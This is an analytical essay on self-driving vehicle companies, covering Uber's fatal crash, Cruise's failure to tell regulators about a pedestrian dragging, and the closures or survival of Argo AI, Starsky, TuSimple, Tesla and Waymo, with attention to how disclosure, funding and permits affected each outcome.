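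The self-driving unit's lack of progress was a more lasting problem. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit before the fatal crash, and Uber was losing close to $1 billion a quarter in 2018. The Information later reported that after five years and about $2.5 billion, the unit's car could not drive more than half a mile without a problem. A manager emailed Khosrowshahi that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". The manager was willing to warn the chief executive, but the email also suggests that more than two years of reform had not produced a reliable car.

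The pandemic then took away much of the money that had paid for the unit. Uber's ride bookings in the second quarter of 2020 were 75 per cent lower than a year earlier, and it cut about a quarter of its staff that spring. The pandemic explains the timing of the sale better than it explains why the unit was worth so little to keep. Most likely, years of heavy spending on a weak product made the unit vulnerable, the crash delayed its work and reduced its support, and the pandemic led Uber to sell it. Uber could also manage without its own self-driving cars. By April 2025 it was offering rides in Waymo's vehicles in Austin, and Khosrowshahi was saying that self-driving cars had to be about ten times safer than human drivers to win people's trust (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

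A fatal crash could stop all testing overnight, even if it did not end the unit, and this was already true when the managers removed the second operator. The threat changed little before the crash, while the death itself led to two operators, working emergency brakes and a safety department within nine months. The unit's leaders seem to have had very little fear of a crash. They were afraid of disappointing their chief executive, and that fear shaped how they ran the tests. The case therefore does not show that fear of a crash is useless, but it does count against the view that having a lot to lose is enough to make a company careful.

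## Did the threat lead Cruise to withhold what happened?

Unlike Uber, whose managers made their worst decisions before their test car killed someone, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary Cruise made its most damaging decisions in the hours after a crash, when staff had to tell regulators and reporters what their car had done to a pedestrian. The record of this period is unusually full because Cruise and General Motors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out who had known what. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. In January 2024, Cruise published the firm's report and filed it with the CPUC, along with a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

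### Expansion in 2023

Cruise opened its driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. By 2023 hundreds of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis were working in the city. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), describes dozens of complaints from emergency crews about cars that blocked roads or disrupted their work. In August 2023, after a contentious hearing, the CPUC expanded both companies' permission to charge the public for rides. A week later a Cruise car with a green light failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on. The collision injured the robotaxi's passenger, and the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet.

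Cruise kept planning to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record may have reassured its leaders, but, as at Uber, the cars had driven too little to show how often they would kill someone. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

### The crash

At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light to cross Market Street, beside a human-driven Nissan. Both cars moved forward when the light changed. A woman stepped onto the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

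*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses Exponent's data to show how Cruise's engineering contributed to the crash. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. California law tells drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had also calculated paths for them that led to a collision. But it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, so the car continued as if the lane beside it were safe.

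The woman landed about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software took about half a second to send the brake command, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replied that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked the instant she entered its lane. No real system reacts instantly, but she would probably have been hurt less if the car had braked slightly earlier.

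Cruise had a much weaker excuse for what the car did next. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal impact, but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat that lane as a place to stop.

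The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped only because her body interfered with a wheel, which the software treated as a fault. It could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have stopped to find out what had happened.

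Cruise could have programmed the car to wait for a remote operator after any collision that might involve a person. Koopman suspected that Cruise had it pull over immediately instead because the public and the city had heavily criticised its cars for blocking traffic. The unredacted parts of Exponent's analysis do not explain the choice, so his explanation is a guess. If he is right, a design meant to prevent frequent embarrassment over blocked traffic made a rare accident worse.

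### Who knew that night

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. Cruise interviewed them more than a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one saw her land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one contractor declined an interview and the other did not reply.

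Another contractor reached the scene at about 10.17 pm and found blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the company's incident database by 2.23 am.

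People working for Cruise therefore had strong evidence of the dragging within an hour, but they do not seem to have passed it on to the company's leaders. Cruise at first rated the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the most serious category. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night. Koopman warned that such statements were easy to misunderstand, because the remote operators were contractors, not employees. He also found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, although a bystander had.

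Employees who joined the online "war room" that night soon focused mainly on press coverage. Early stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had not mentioned it. Cruise had video proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first. The vice-president for global government affairs wrote to her boss that "we are under siege". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, chose a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting her, and insisted on approving anything that went to the media. The communications team prepared a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was false.

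At 3.45 am an engineer posted in the war room's chat channel that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, he said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 am crisis meeting that covered the car's further movement. Vogt responded to the news by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place. He thought the result "might be quite powerful", according to a message the blogger Dan Luu quotes in his notes on the report.

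The senior leaders met at 6.45 am and decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. One participant recalled that they thought they would lose credibility by editing it. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, and several news organisations published this.

Early that afternoon, engineers asked Cruise's leaders whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. Uber had grounded its test cars the day after its crash, but Cruise kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks in cars that might have done the same thing.

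### What Cruise told each regulator

Cruise planned to show the officials it met on 3 October a 45-second video from the car's cameras, which showed the dragging, and then answer questions. Staff said the video would speak for itself. Before the meeting with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The engineer who was going to play the video prepared an explanation in case anyone asked about the movement, but nobody planned to raise it first.

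The engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video during the NHTSA meeting. At least two participants also recalled that he paused it after the initial impact to answer questions and forgot to restart it. The officials thanked Cruise for contacting them so quickly and left without knowing about the dragging. Cruise sent them the full video less than three hours later.

That afternoon Cruise also filed the written report that NHTSA then required within a day of a serious crash. NHTSA's form asked for details of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account stopped at the collision. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. The deputy general counsel, who had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning, approved the text, as did the communications director.

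The DMV's director watched the video at Cruise's offices while his colleagues joined online. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered showing the whole video, with interruptions. The DMV insisted that the footage had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security staff examined the engineer's computer but could not determine who was right. In any case, nobody from the company told the DMV that the Cruise car had dragged the woman.

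According to Luu, the deputy general counsel messaged a colleague shortly afterwards that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian", and described this as a concern. Others were relieved. One employee who had been in the meeting reportedly said something like "we dodged a bullet", and nobody called the DMV to make sure it understood that the car had moved.

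The last meeting of the day, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, went differently because the video worked. One official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen the video before and were shocked.

| Audience | What Cruise conveyed on 3 October | Access to the full video |
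|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, and confirmation of the dragging when asked | Shown on 3 October |
| NHTSA | An interrupted video and a written report that omitted the dragging | Received on 3 October |
| California DMV | A video of disputed length, with no mention of the dragging | Received on 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call, with no mention of the dragging | Received on 19 October |
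| Reporters | A video that left out the dragging, and a false statement that the car had stopped immediately | None |

Employees at Cruise's headquarters knew about the dragging about six hours after the accident. Cruise gave the full video to the DMV ten days later and to the CPUC 16 days later. It met NHTSA's one-day deadline with a report that left out the dragging, so the deadline did little to speed up a complete written account, which NHTSA did not receive until early November.

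### How the regulators reacted

On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, as a local politician had told him. Cruise decided not to answer because it did not want another round of news stories. *Forbes* published the allegation the next day.

The DMV asked for the full video on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation that left out the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials wanted the original 45 seconds of footage, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a tense meeting on 16 October, a highway patrol official told Cruise that it had a duty to volunteer facts like the dragging. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

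The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In notes for a call about it, Cruise's staff complained that such investigations were punitive and "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry".

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's silence had made it harder to judge the danger. Concealment can thus affect safety as well as trust. Cruise's leaders had already rejected their engineers' suggestion to ground the fleet, and for much of October the regulator that could have overruled them lacked the full facts.

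Vogt finally disclosed the dragging in a blog post that day. He also wrote that Cruise had proactively shared information, including the full video, with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA shortly after the incident. The CPUC, which had waited 17 days for the video, accused Cruise of misleading the public.

### Did Cruise mean to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best argument was that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to send the full video to NHTSA and show it to city officials on the same day. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had also decided against a shorter video because they didn't want anyone to accuse them of hiding something.

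NHTSA later concluded that Cruise's written reports had omitted important information. Cruise replied that it had reviewed the reports reasonably and in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter, but agreed in September 2024 to pay a penalty. In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise complied with a three-year agreement.

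A company may admit to a charge because a trial would cost it more, so the admission does not prove what any one employee was thinking. But Cruise had given the prosecutors access to witnesses and some confidential legal documents, so the prosecutors probably knew the evidence well. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Koopman advised readers to assume that a law firm in that position would resolve any ambiguity in its client's favour.

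Both accounts may be largely right, because they concentrate on different events. Quinn Emanuel gave most weight to the meetings, where playing the full video was a foolish but possibly honest way to disclose what had happened. The criminal charge was about the written report, and a bad internet connection can't explain why that left out the dragging. Cruise's lawyers later drafted a defence arguing that the form was only meant to notify NHTSA of a crash. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system disagreed. Perhaps the lawyers sincerely misread the form, but it plainly called for a description of what happened after the crash, and their interpretation conveniently justified leaving out the fact they most expected to have to explain.

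### Fear, hostility or disorder

Disorder explains many of the details. The full video was ready at 2.14 am, but nobody at Cruise got a notification for another four hours. Staff abandoned their crisis handbook because it required too much manual work. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The leaders disbanded the war room within a day of the crash. For the report due after ten days, the same paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and told NHTSA there was nothing new. A retired self-driving executive told Luu that a company becomes terrible at handling incidents if it can cover up the small ones until a big one happens.

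However, if disorder were the whole explanation, some of the mistakes should have made Cruise look worse. Staff might have forgotten to mention the Nissan in some meetings, for example. Instead, they consistently blamed the Nissan and failed to mention the dragging unprompted. Disorder let errors go uncorrected, but it does not explain why they so often favoured the company.

Hostility to regulators and critics helps explain the pattern. The senior vice-president for government affairs wrote that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". After the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel agreed with a colleague who called the regulators' questions "insane hypotheticals". Koopman thinks a common attitude in the industry is that companies shouldn't volunteer information regulators haven't requested. Employees with that attitude could have thought they were cooperating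 because they answered questions and offered more briefings, even though they left regulators to discover the most important fact themselves.

Cruise's leaders were also afraid, but in their messages from that night they worried about headlines and blame, and gave little sign that they expected to lose their permits. Their behaviour over the next three weeks also suggests that they did not expect it. Neither the chief legal officer nor the senior vice-president joined the call on 13 October about NHTSA's investigation. After the angry DMV meeting on 16 October, Vogt went on a work trip to Tokyo. When a consultant warned on 23 October that a suspension was coming, the vice-president who took the call was astonished.

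A company that feared ruin and thought carefully about it would probably have disclosed the dragging. Under the hide-or-disclose rule, silence makes sense only if discovery is unlikely or disclosure would be about as damaging as being caught. Firefighters had pulled the woman from under the car, and pictures on social media showed where it had stopped. An engineer warned colleagues on the morning of 3 October that outsiders could compare these pictures with Cruise's own video and work out that the car had moved. Discovery was close to certain, and the immediate harm from disclosure that executives discussed was another day of bad press.

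The best explanation is that fear of bad publicity and a habit of telling regulators only what they asked made the omissions attractive, and that Cruise was too disorganized for anyone to correct them. This supports the view that fear leads companies to hide their failures, but only if fear of embarrassment counts. Greater fear of losing the permits might have made Cruise more honest. General Motors, which owned about 79 per cent of the company, pushed it to include the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, over the objection of one of Cruise's lawyers. This is weak evidence that fear is useful, because the DMV had already suspended the permits by then.

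### What it cost

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise told NHTSA it was pausing driverless operations in every city |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to correct the software |
| By mid-December 2023 | Vogt had resigned, others involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had announced the loss of 24 per cent of its jobs |
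| May 2024 | The press reported a settlement with the injured woman of between $8 million and $12 million |
| 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work |

The federal settlements also put Cruise under closer supervision. It had to send NHTSA regular reports and meet agency officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). Prosecutors required a safety compliance programme with annual reports. They said they had been lenient partly because Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and parted with the employees responsible. But Cruise had offered its cooperation only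 after learning of the government's investigation, so the leniency did not reward self-reporting.

The federal penalties and the CPUC settlement (amount from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*) total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis, so the penalties came to about 0.02 per cent of its investment. The investment is only a rough measure of what General Motors lost, since it kept some of the technology and engineers for its own cars. An executive who looked only at the fines would have had very little reason to be candid. The suspension was a far greater threat, because it immediately stopped Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco and left the company without the expansion that was supposed to justify its spending.

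Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been honest, because the DMV also objected to how the car had behaved. But in August the DMV had responded to the collision with the fire engine by halving the fleet, and it could have imposed a similar limit again. Koopman thought the suspension was arguably more a reaction to feeling deceived than to the crash itself. If so, Cruise's leaders lost their whole driverless service, when they might have lost only part of their fleet, because they withheld what happened. They withheld it mainly to avoid a few more unpleasant headlines.

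## Was it the accident that closed these companies?

Uber gave up its self-driving unit, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, each within three years of a terrible accident. Several competitors closed without a comparable accident, and Tesla has carried on after fatal ones, though an executive at another company could easily conclude from Uber and Cruise that one crash is enough to end a business. If funders often abandon self-driving vehicles even without an accident, a company has less to lose from one than these two cases suggest, and so less reason to pay to prevent it.

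### How Argo AI lost its owners

Argo AI developed self-driving cars for Ford and Volkswagen, which each owned 39 per cent of it, according to Quartz. Ford committed $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen agreed in 2020 to invest $2.6 billion, partly by handing over its European self-driving unit. Argo was then worth about $7.5 billion. Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign* (2022) described the company as more attentive than its rivals to the safety of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

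Ford announced in October 2022 that it was winding Argo down. In Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), its chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that the industry had spent more than $100 billion on self-driving cars and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Ford preferred to develop driver-assistance systems, which it could sell sooner and to more people. It wrote off $2.7 billion and planned to hire several hundred of Argo's staff. Neither Farley nor the finance chief, John Lawler, mentioned an accident when they explained the decision.

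Ford had about $32 billion in cash and could have afforded to continue. But Lawler said that robotaxis would take billions more and that profits were "a long way out", according to AP's *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. Volkswagen then left too, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (2022) that it did so because of Ford's decision.

Argo's engineers probably could not have saved the company by being more careful. Ford objected to how long it would have to wait for a profit, and more testing would have made the wait longer. Ford may also have worried privately that a fatal crash would damage its brand. If so, fear of an accident led it to leave the business rather than spend more on safety.

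### Starsky's argument about investors

Starsky Robotics built trucks that drove themselves on the highway, and a person in an office steered them through the first and last miles. In June 2019 it ran a truck on a public highway with nobody inside, which its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher said no company had done before. It closed in March 2020. Seltz-Axmacher gave several reasons for the failure, including that investors had not rewarded the company's work on safety.

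FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* quotes Seltz-Axmacher's explanation at length. In December 2018, Starsky published a technical account of its approach to safety and offered the story to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving instead. A month later, Seltz-Axmacher met his heads of safety and public relations to discuss how to make safety exciting enough for the press, but they never found a way.

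Investors were a bigger problem. Starsky had worked hard to document and fix the ways its system could fail, and Seltz-Axmacher estimated the chance of a fatal accident on the unmanned run at one in a million. But he thought investors expected founders to lie, so they had no reason to believe him. They also didn't know how hard the run had been, so they couldn't tell whether a competitor might repeat it the following week. Competitors impressed them with trucks that could sometimes change lanes by themselves or drive on ordinary streets. Seltz-Axmacher reckoned that making such a feature reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work than making it work sometimes.

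The figure of one in a million shows why an investor would struggle to check Seltz-Axmacher's work. He told Park, in *Starsky's Seltz-Axmacher on Autonomous Trucks*, that Starsky counted consecutive trips on which the safety driver never had to intervene. A truck that needed help on one trip in 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trips in a row without help, so 300 such trips would be good evidence that a truck needed help less often. Supporting a figure of one in a million in the same way would have taken about three million trips. Starsky presumably relied on its engineers' judgement of how rarely a failure would kill someone, which an investor could test only by going through the engineering records with an expert.

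However, Starsky's investors had several other reasons to say no. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that "timing, more than anything else" was to blame (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). Recent share sales by technology companies had disappointed investors, the trucking industry had been in recession for about 18 months, and the hoped-for breakthroughs in AI had not arrived. Starsky was trying to raise $20 million when the round failed in November 2019.

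Starsky also planned to operate trucks itself instead of selling software to trucking companies. Seltz-Axmacher said venture capitalists would rather back a $1 billion business with a 90 per cent margin than a $5 billion business with a 50 per cent margin, though the second would earn almost three times as much. In Overdrive's *‘Venture capital is a little fickle’*, a former colleague, Schlegel, similarly thought investors wanted to pay for engineers and sell their idea to somebody else, and had little interest in a company that owned trucks.

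The product was also a long way from ready. Seltz-Axmacher told Park that Starsky would probably have needed another couple of years of work to drive the same eight-mile stretch all day, every day. An investor who believed all of Starsky's safety claims could still have decided that two more years of spending was too much.

A good test would compare two start-ups with the same business plan, one careful and one not. Starsky differed from its competitors in both its plan and its caution, so its closure can't show which difference put investors off. By the time it closed, it had raised about $20 million, while TuSimple, a competitor that planned to run trucks without remote drivers, had raised about $298 million. But the companies investors preferred did not do well either. Embark sold itself for $71 million in 2023, and TuSimple left the United States.

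Seltz-Axmacher is convincing about why investors can't see safety work, but less convincing about how much this contributed to Starsky's closure. His argument does suggest a use for permits besides punishment. He pointed out that several states already let companies run trucks with nobody inside, so Starsky didn't have to prove to a regulator in those states that its trucks were safe. If only careful companies can get a permit, as California intends with its requirement for a safety case, investors who can't judge the engineering can at least see which companies have one.

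### TuSimple's crash and its other troubles

On 6 April 2022 a TuSimple truck, with a safety driver at the wheel, suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 in Arizona, crossed a lane of traffic and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. The company grounded its trucks and told federal regulators, but most people learned of the crash months later, when someone leaked a video to a YouTube channel.

The chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, blamed human error, saying that two employees in the truck had tried to switch the self-driving system back on before its computer was ready, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. According to an internal document, someone had indeed not restarted the system properly, but the truck had then carried out a left-turn command from about two and a half minutes earlier. Specialists quoted in Jalopnik's *Autonomous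 Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues* saw this as evidence of fundamental problems with the technology. They had the better argument, because people will sometimes press a button too early, and a truck that responds by carrying out an old command is badly designed. TuSimple later accepted that both its computer system and the safety driver were responsible.

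The federal truck safety agency closed its inquiry into the crash by March 2023 without a penalty, and NHTSA never opened an investigation, according to TuSimple (2023). The company had first sold its shares at $40 in April 2021, and by March 2023 they were trading at $1.80. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, investors began pulling out of technology start-ups in late 2021, several months before the truck hit the barrier.

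TuSimple also had a scandal that had little to do with road safety. Its co-founder Mo Chen had started a Chinese trucking company, Hydron, and SupplyChainBrain reported that the FBI and two other federal bodies were investigating whether TuSimple had improperly given Hydron money and technology. Independent directors fired Hou at the end of October 2022. Ten days later, Hou and Chen used their voting shares to remove the directors. Navistar, which was going to build TuSimple's driverless truck, ended the partnership in December.

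Without Navistar, TuSimple had no source for a truck with the backup systems that driverless operation needs, and many customers cancelled their reservations. One of them, Loadsmith, had planned to take 350 trucks but instead ordered 800 self-driving systems from a competitor. TuSimple also lost money hauling freight, as FreightWaves' *TuSimple prepares to exit US autonomous trucking market* explains. The company looked for a buyer for its American business and found none. In December 2023 it announced that it would close the business and lay off 75 per cent of its remaining American staff, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple to Wind Down US Operations, Lay Off 150 Employees*.

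The crash may have contributed to the split by damaging Navistar's trust. TuSimple had not told Navistar about it promptly, and Michael Grahe, a Navistar vice-president, said the company was "not fully happy with the transparency of this situation", according to FreightWaves' *Truck Tech*. But at that point Grahe was talking about better communication next time. The Hydron investigations and the fight over control of TuSimple are more likely reasons for the split, because they gave Navistar cause to worry about where TuSimple's technology might go and who would run the company.

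FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M* reported that TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million to shareholders who accused it of inflating its safety record and hiding insiders' control of Hydron. TuSimple denied wrongdoing. The settlement doesn't show how much of the money was for each accusation. Still, all of it was over what TuSimple had allegedly told shareholders or hidden from them, while the government did not fine the company for the crash.

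Other companies learned from the accident. Michael Fleming, who then ran the competing truck developer Torc Robotics, said Torc had changed its procedures because of it. He said Torc sometimes stops its own fleet when another company has an accident, and had studied the NTSB's report on Uber's crash to see what it was missing. Near misses are valuable because companies can learn from them in this way, although in this case the learning began in public, with a leaked video.

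### Tesla's verdict

Tesla faces a different kind of threat, because most of its business is selling cars to people who drive them. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, can steer and brake, but the driver must stay attentive.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

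In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. In July, business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce had asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires, according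 to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court applied that limit to the $42.6 million in compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

The victims' lawyers also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury may have held this against the company when it set the punitive damages, but it didn't have to explain the amount. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reported that a family in another lawsuit had asked a Florida court to end the case in its favour because Tesla had allegedly refused several times to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars.

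Crash data can also clear a company, so one that keeps good records and shares them will sometimes benefit. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla has been less open about its own robotaxis. In its 2025 reports to NHTSA, it marked its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not how. This makes it hard to judge criticism of the service, such as the "fundamental performance gap" described by the news site Electrek and quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*.

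None of this has come close to ending Tesla. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a large carmaker can pay $243 million out of its earnings. Tesla could also reduce later verdicts by lobbying for limits on liability, without making its cars safer. According to 快科技, a firm that lobbies for Tesla in Florida had recently begun working on liability for driver-assistance systems, and a state senator had proposed a bill to limit that liability, but the bill stalled in committee in March 2026. Regulators could hurt Tesla more by halting its sales. California had considered doing so over Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, but Claims Journal reported that the company avoided a halt.

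### Waymo and its regulators

Waymo depends on the same California permits that Cruise lost, and it has given regulators many reasons to object. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the school-bus recall had worked. Five days later, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

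In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision and said its car had braked faster than a human driver probably would have. The company raised $16 billion at about the same time, according to Tech Brew. Its investors had evidently decided that neither the school buses nor the collision threatened the business, or that the possible profits were worth the risk.

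Waymo also reported a more violent crash in Los Angeles in September 2026. It said an SUV sped across three lanes in the wrong direction and hit the front of a Waymo car that was slowing to give way. The SUV's driver went to hospital with what Waymo described as alleged serious injuries. The report, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, omits the exact date and streets but describes how both vehicles moved. Readers have only Waymo's version, but they can compare it with police or witness accounts.

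Waymo also publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the cities where it operates. These comparisons are most reliable for severe crashes, which the police nearly always record. They are less reliable for minor ones, because Waymo's cars record every scrape and people often don't report theirs, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. A fleet that avoids difficult roads and hours will also look safer than it is.

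Waymo's fleet is now big enough for deaths to become a useful measure. American drivers average one fatal crash every 3.6 million hours. If the 2,895 cars in NHTSA's inquiry each drove 12 hours a day, they would log that many hours in about 104 days, so at the human rate they would be in three or four fatal crashes a year. If they were ten times safer, they would still be in one about every three years. Waymo therefore can't plan on avoiding fatal crashes. It needs regulators and investors to judge a death against its whole record, and it can hope for that only if they trust the record.

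### Which companies survived

| Program | Serious incident | What the company disclosed | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky | None blamed for its closure | Published its approach to safety | Venture capitalists | Closed in 2020 |
| Argo AI | None blamed for its closure | No accident to explain | Ford and Volkswagen | Closed from October 2022 |
| TuSimple | Truck hit a barrier in 2022, no injuries | Told regulators, but not its partner promptly | Shareholders | Left the US from December 2023 |
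| Uber's unit | Car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Stopped tests the next day and worked with investigators | Uber and outside investors | Went to Aurora in 2020 |
| Cruise | Car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023 | Left out the dragging | Mainly General Motors | Lost its funding in 2024 |
| Tesla | Fatal crashes, including one in 2019 | Disputed crash data and kept descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential | Mainly car buyers | Still operating |
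| Waymo | Car hit a child in 2026, minor injuries | Reported the collision and publishes crash data | Alphabet and outside investors | Still operating |

The severity of a company's accidents is a poor predictor of whether it survived. Tesla continued after fatal crashes, while Argo and Starsky closed without any deaths and TuSimple left the United States after a crash that hurt nobody.

Candour doesn't distinguish the companies that closed from those that survived either, since Starsky was open about its safety work and failed, while Tesla has fought over evidence and stayed in business. But it seems to have mattered a great deal at Cruise, which withheld the facts from a regulator that could stop its cars the same day. The people who accused Tesla of withholding evidence could only win money from it, years later. A company probably risks most by hiding an accident from whoever can shut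 it down.

Permits make an accident more dangerous to a company in the short term, because a suspension takes effect immediately, while a verdict may take six years. But depending on permits doesn't make ruin inevitable. Waymo depends on them too, and so far it has lost only its access to freeways.

Funding best matches which programs survived. Tesla could support itself with car sales, and Alphabet has backed Waymo since it began as a Google project in 2009, while every program that closed had lost its funders' support or run short of money. But this explanation is partly circular, because a company closes when the money stops. Patient funders are also hard to recognise in advance. In 2020 Ford and Volkswagen looked like ideal owners for Argo, and General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up. A better test is whether the funder has a commercial reason to continue.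 Tesla had a product that already sold, and Waymo had paying passengers and a lead over its competitors, whereas Ford expected no profit from Argo for years.

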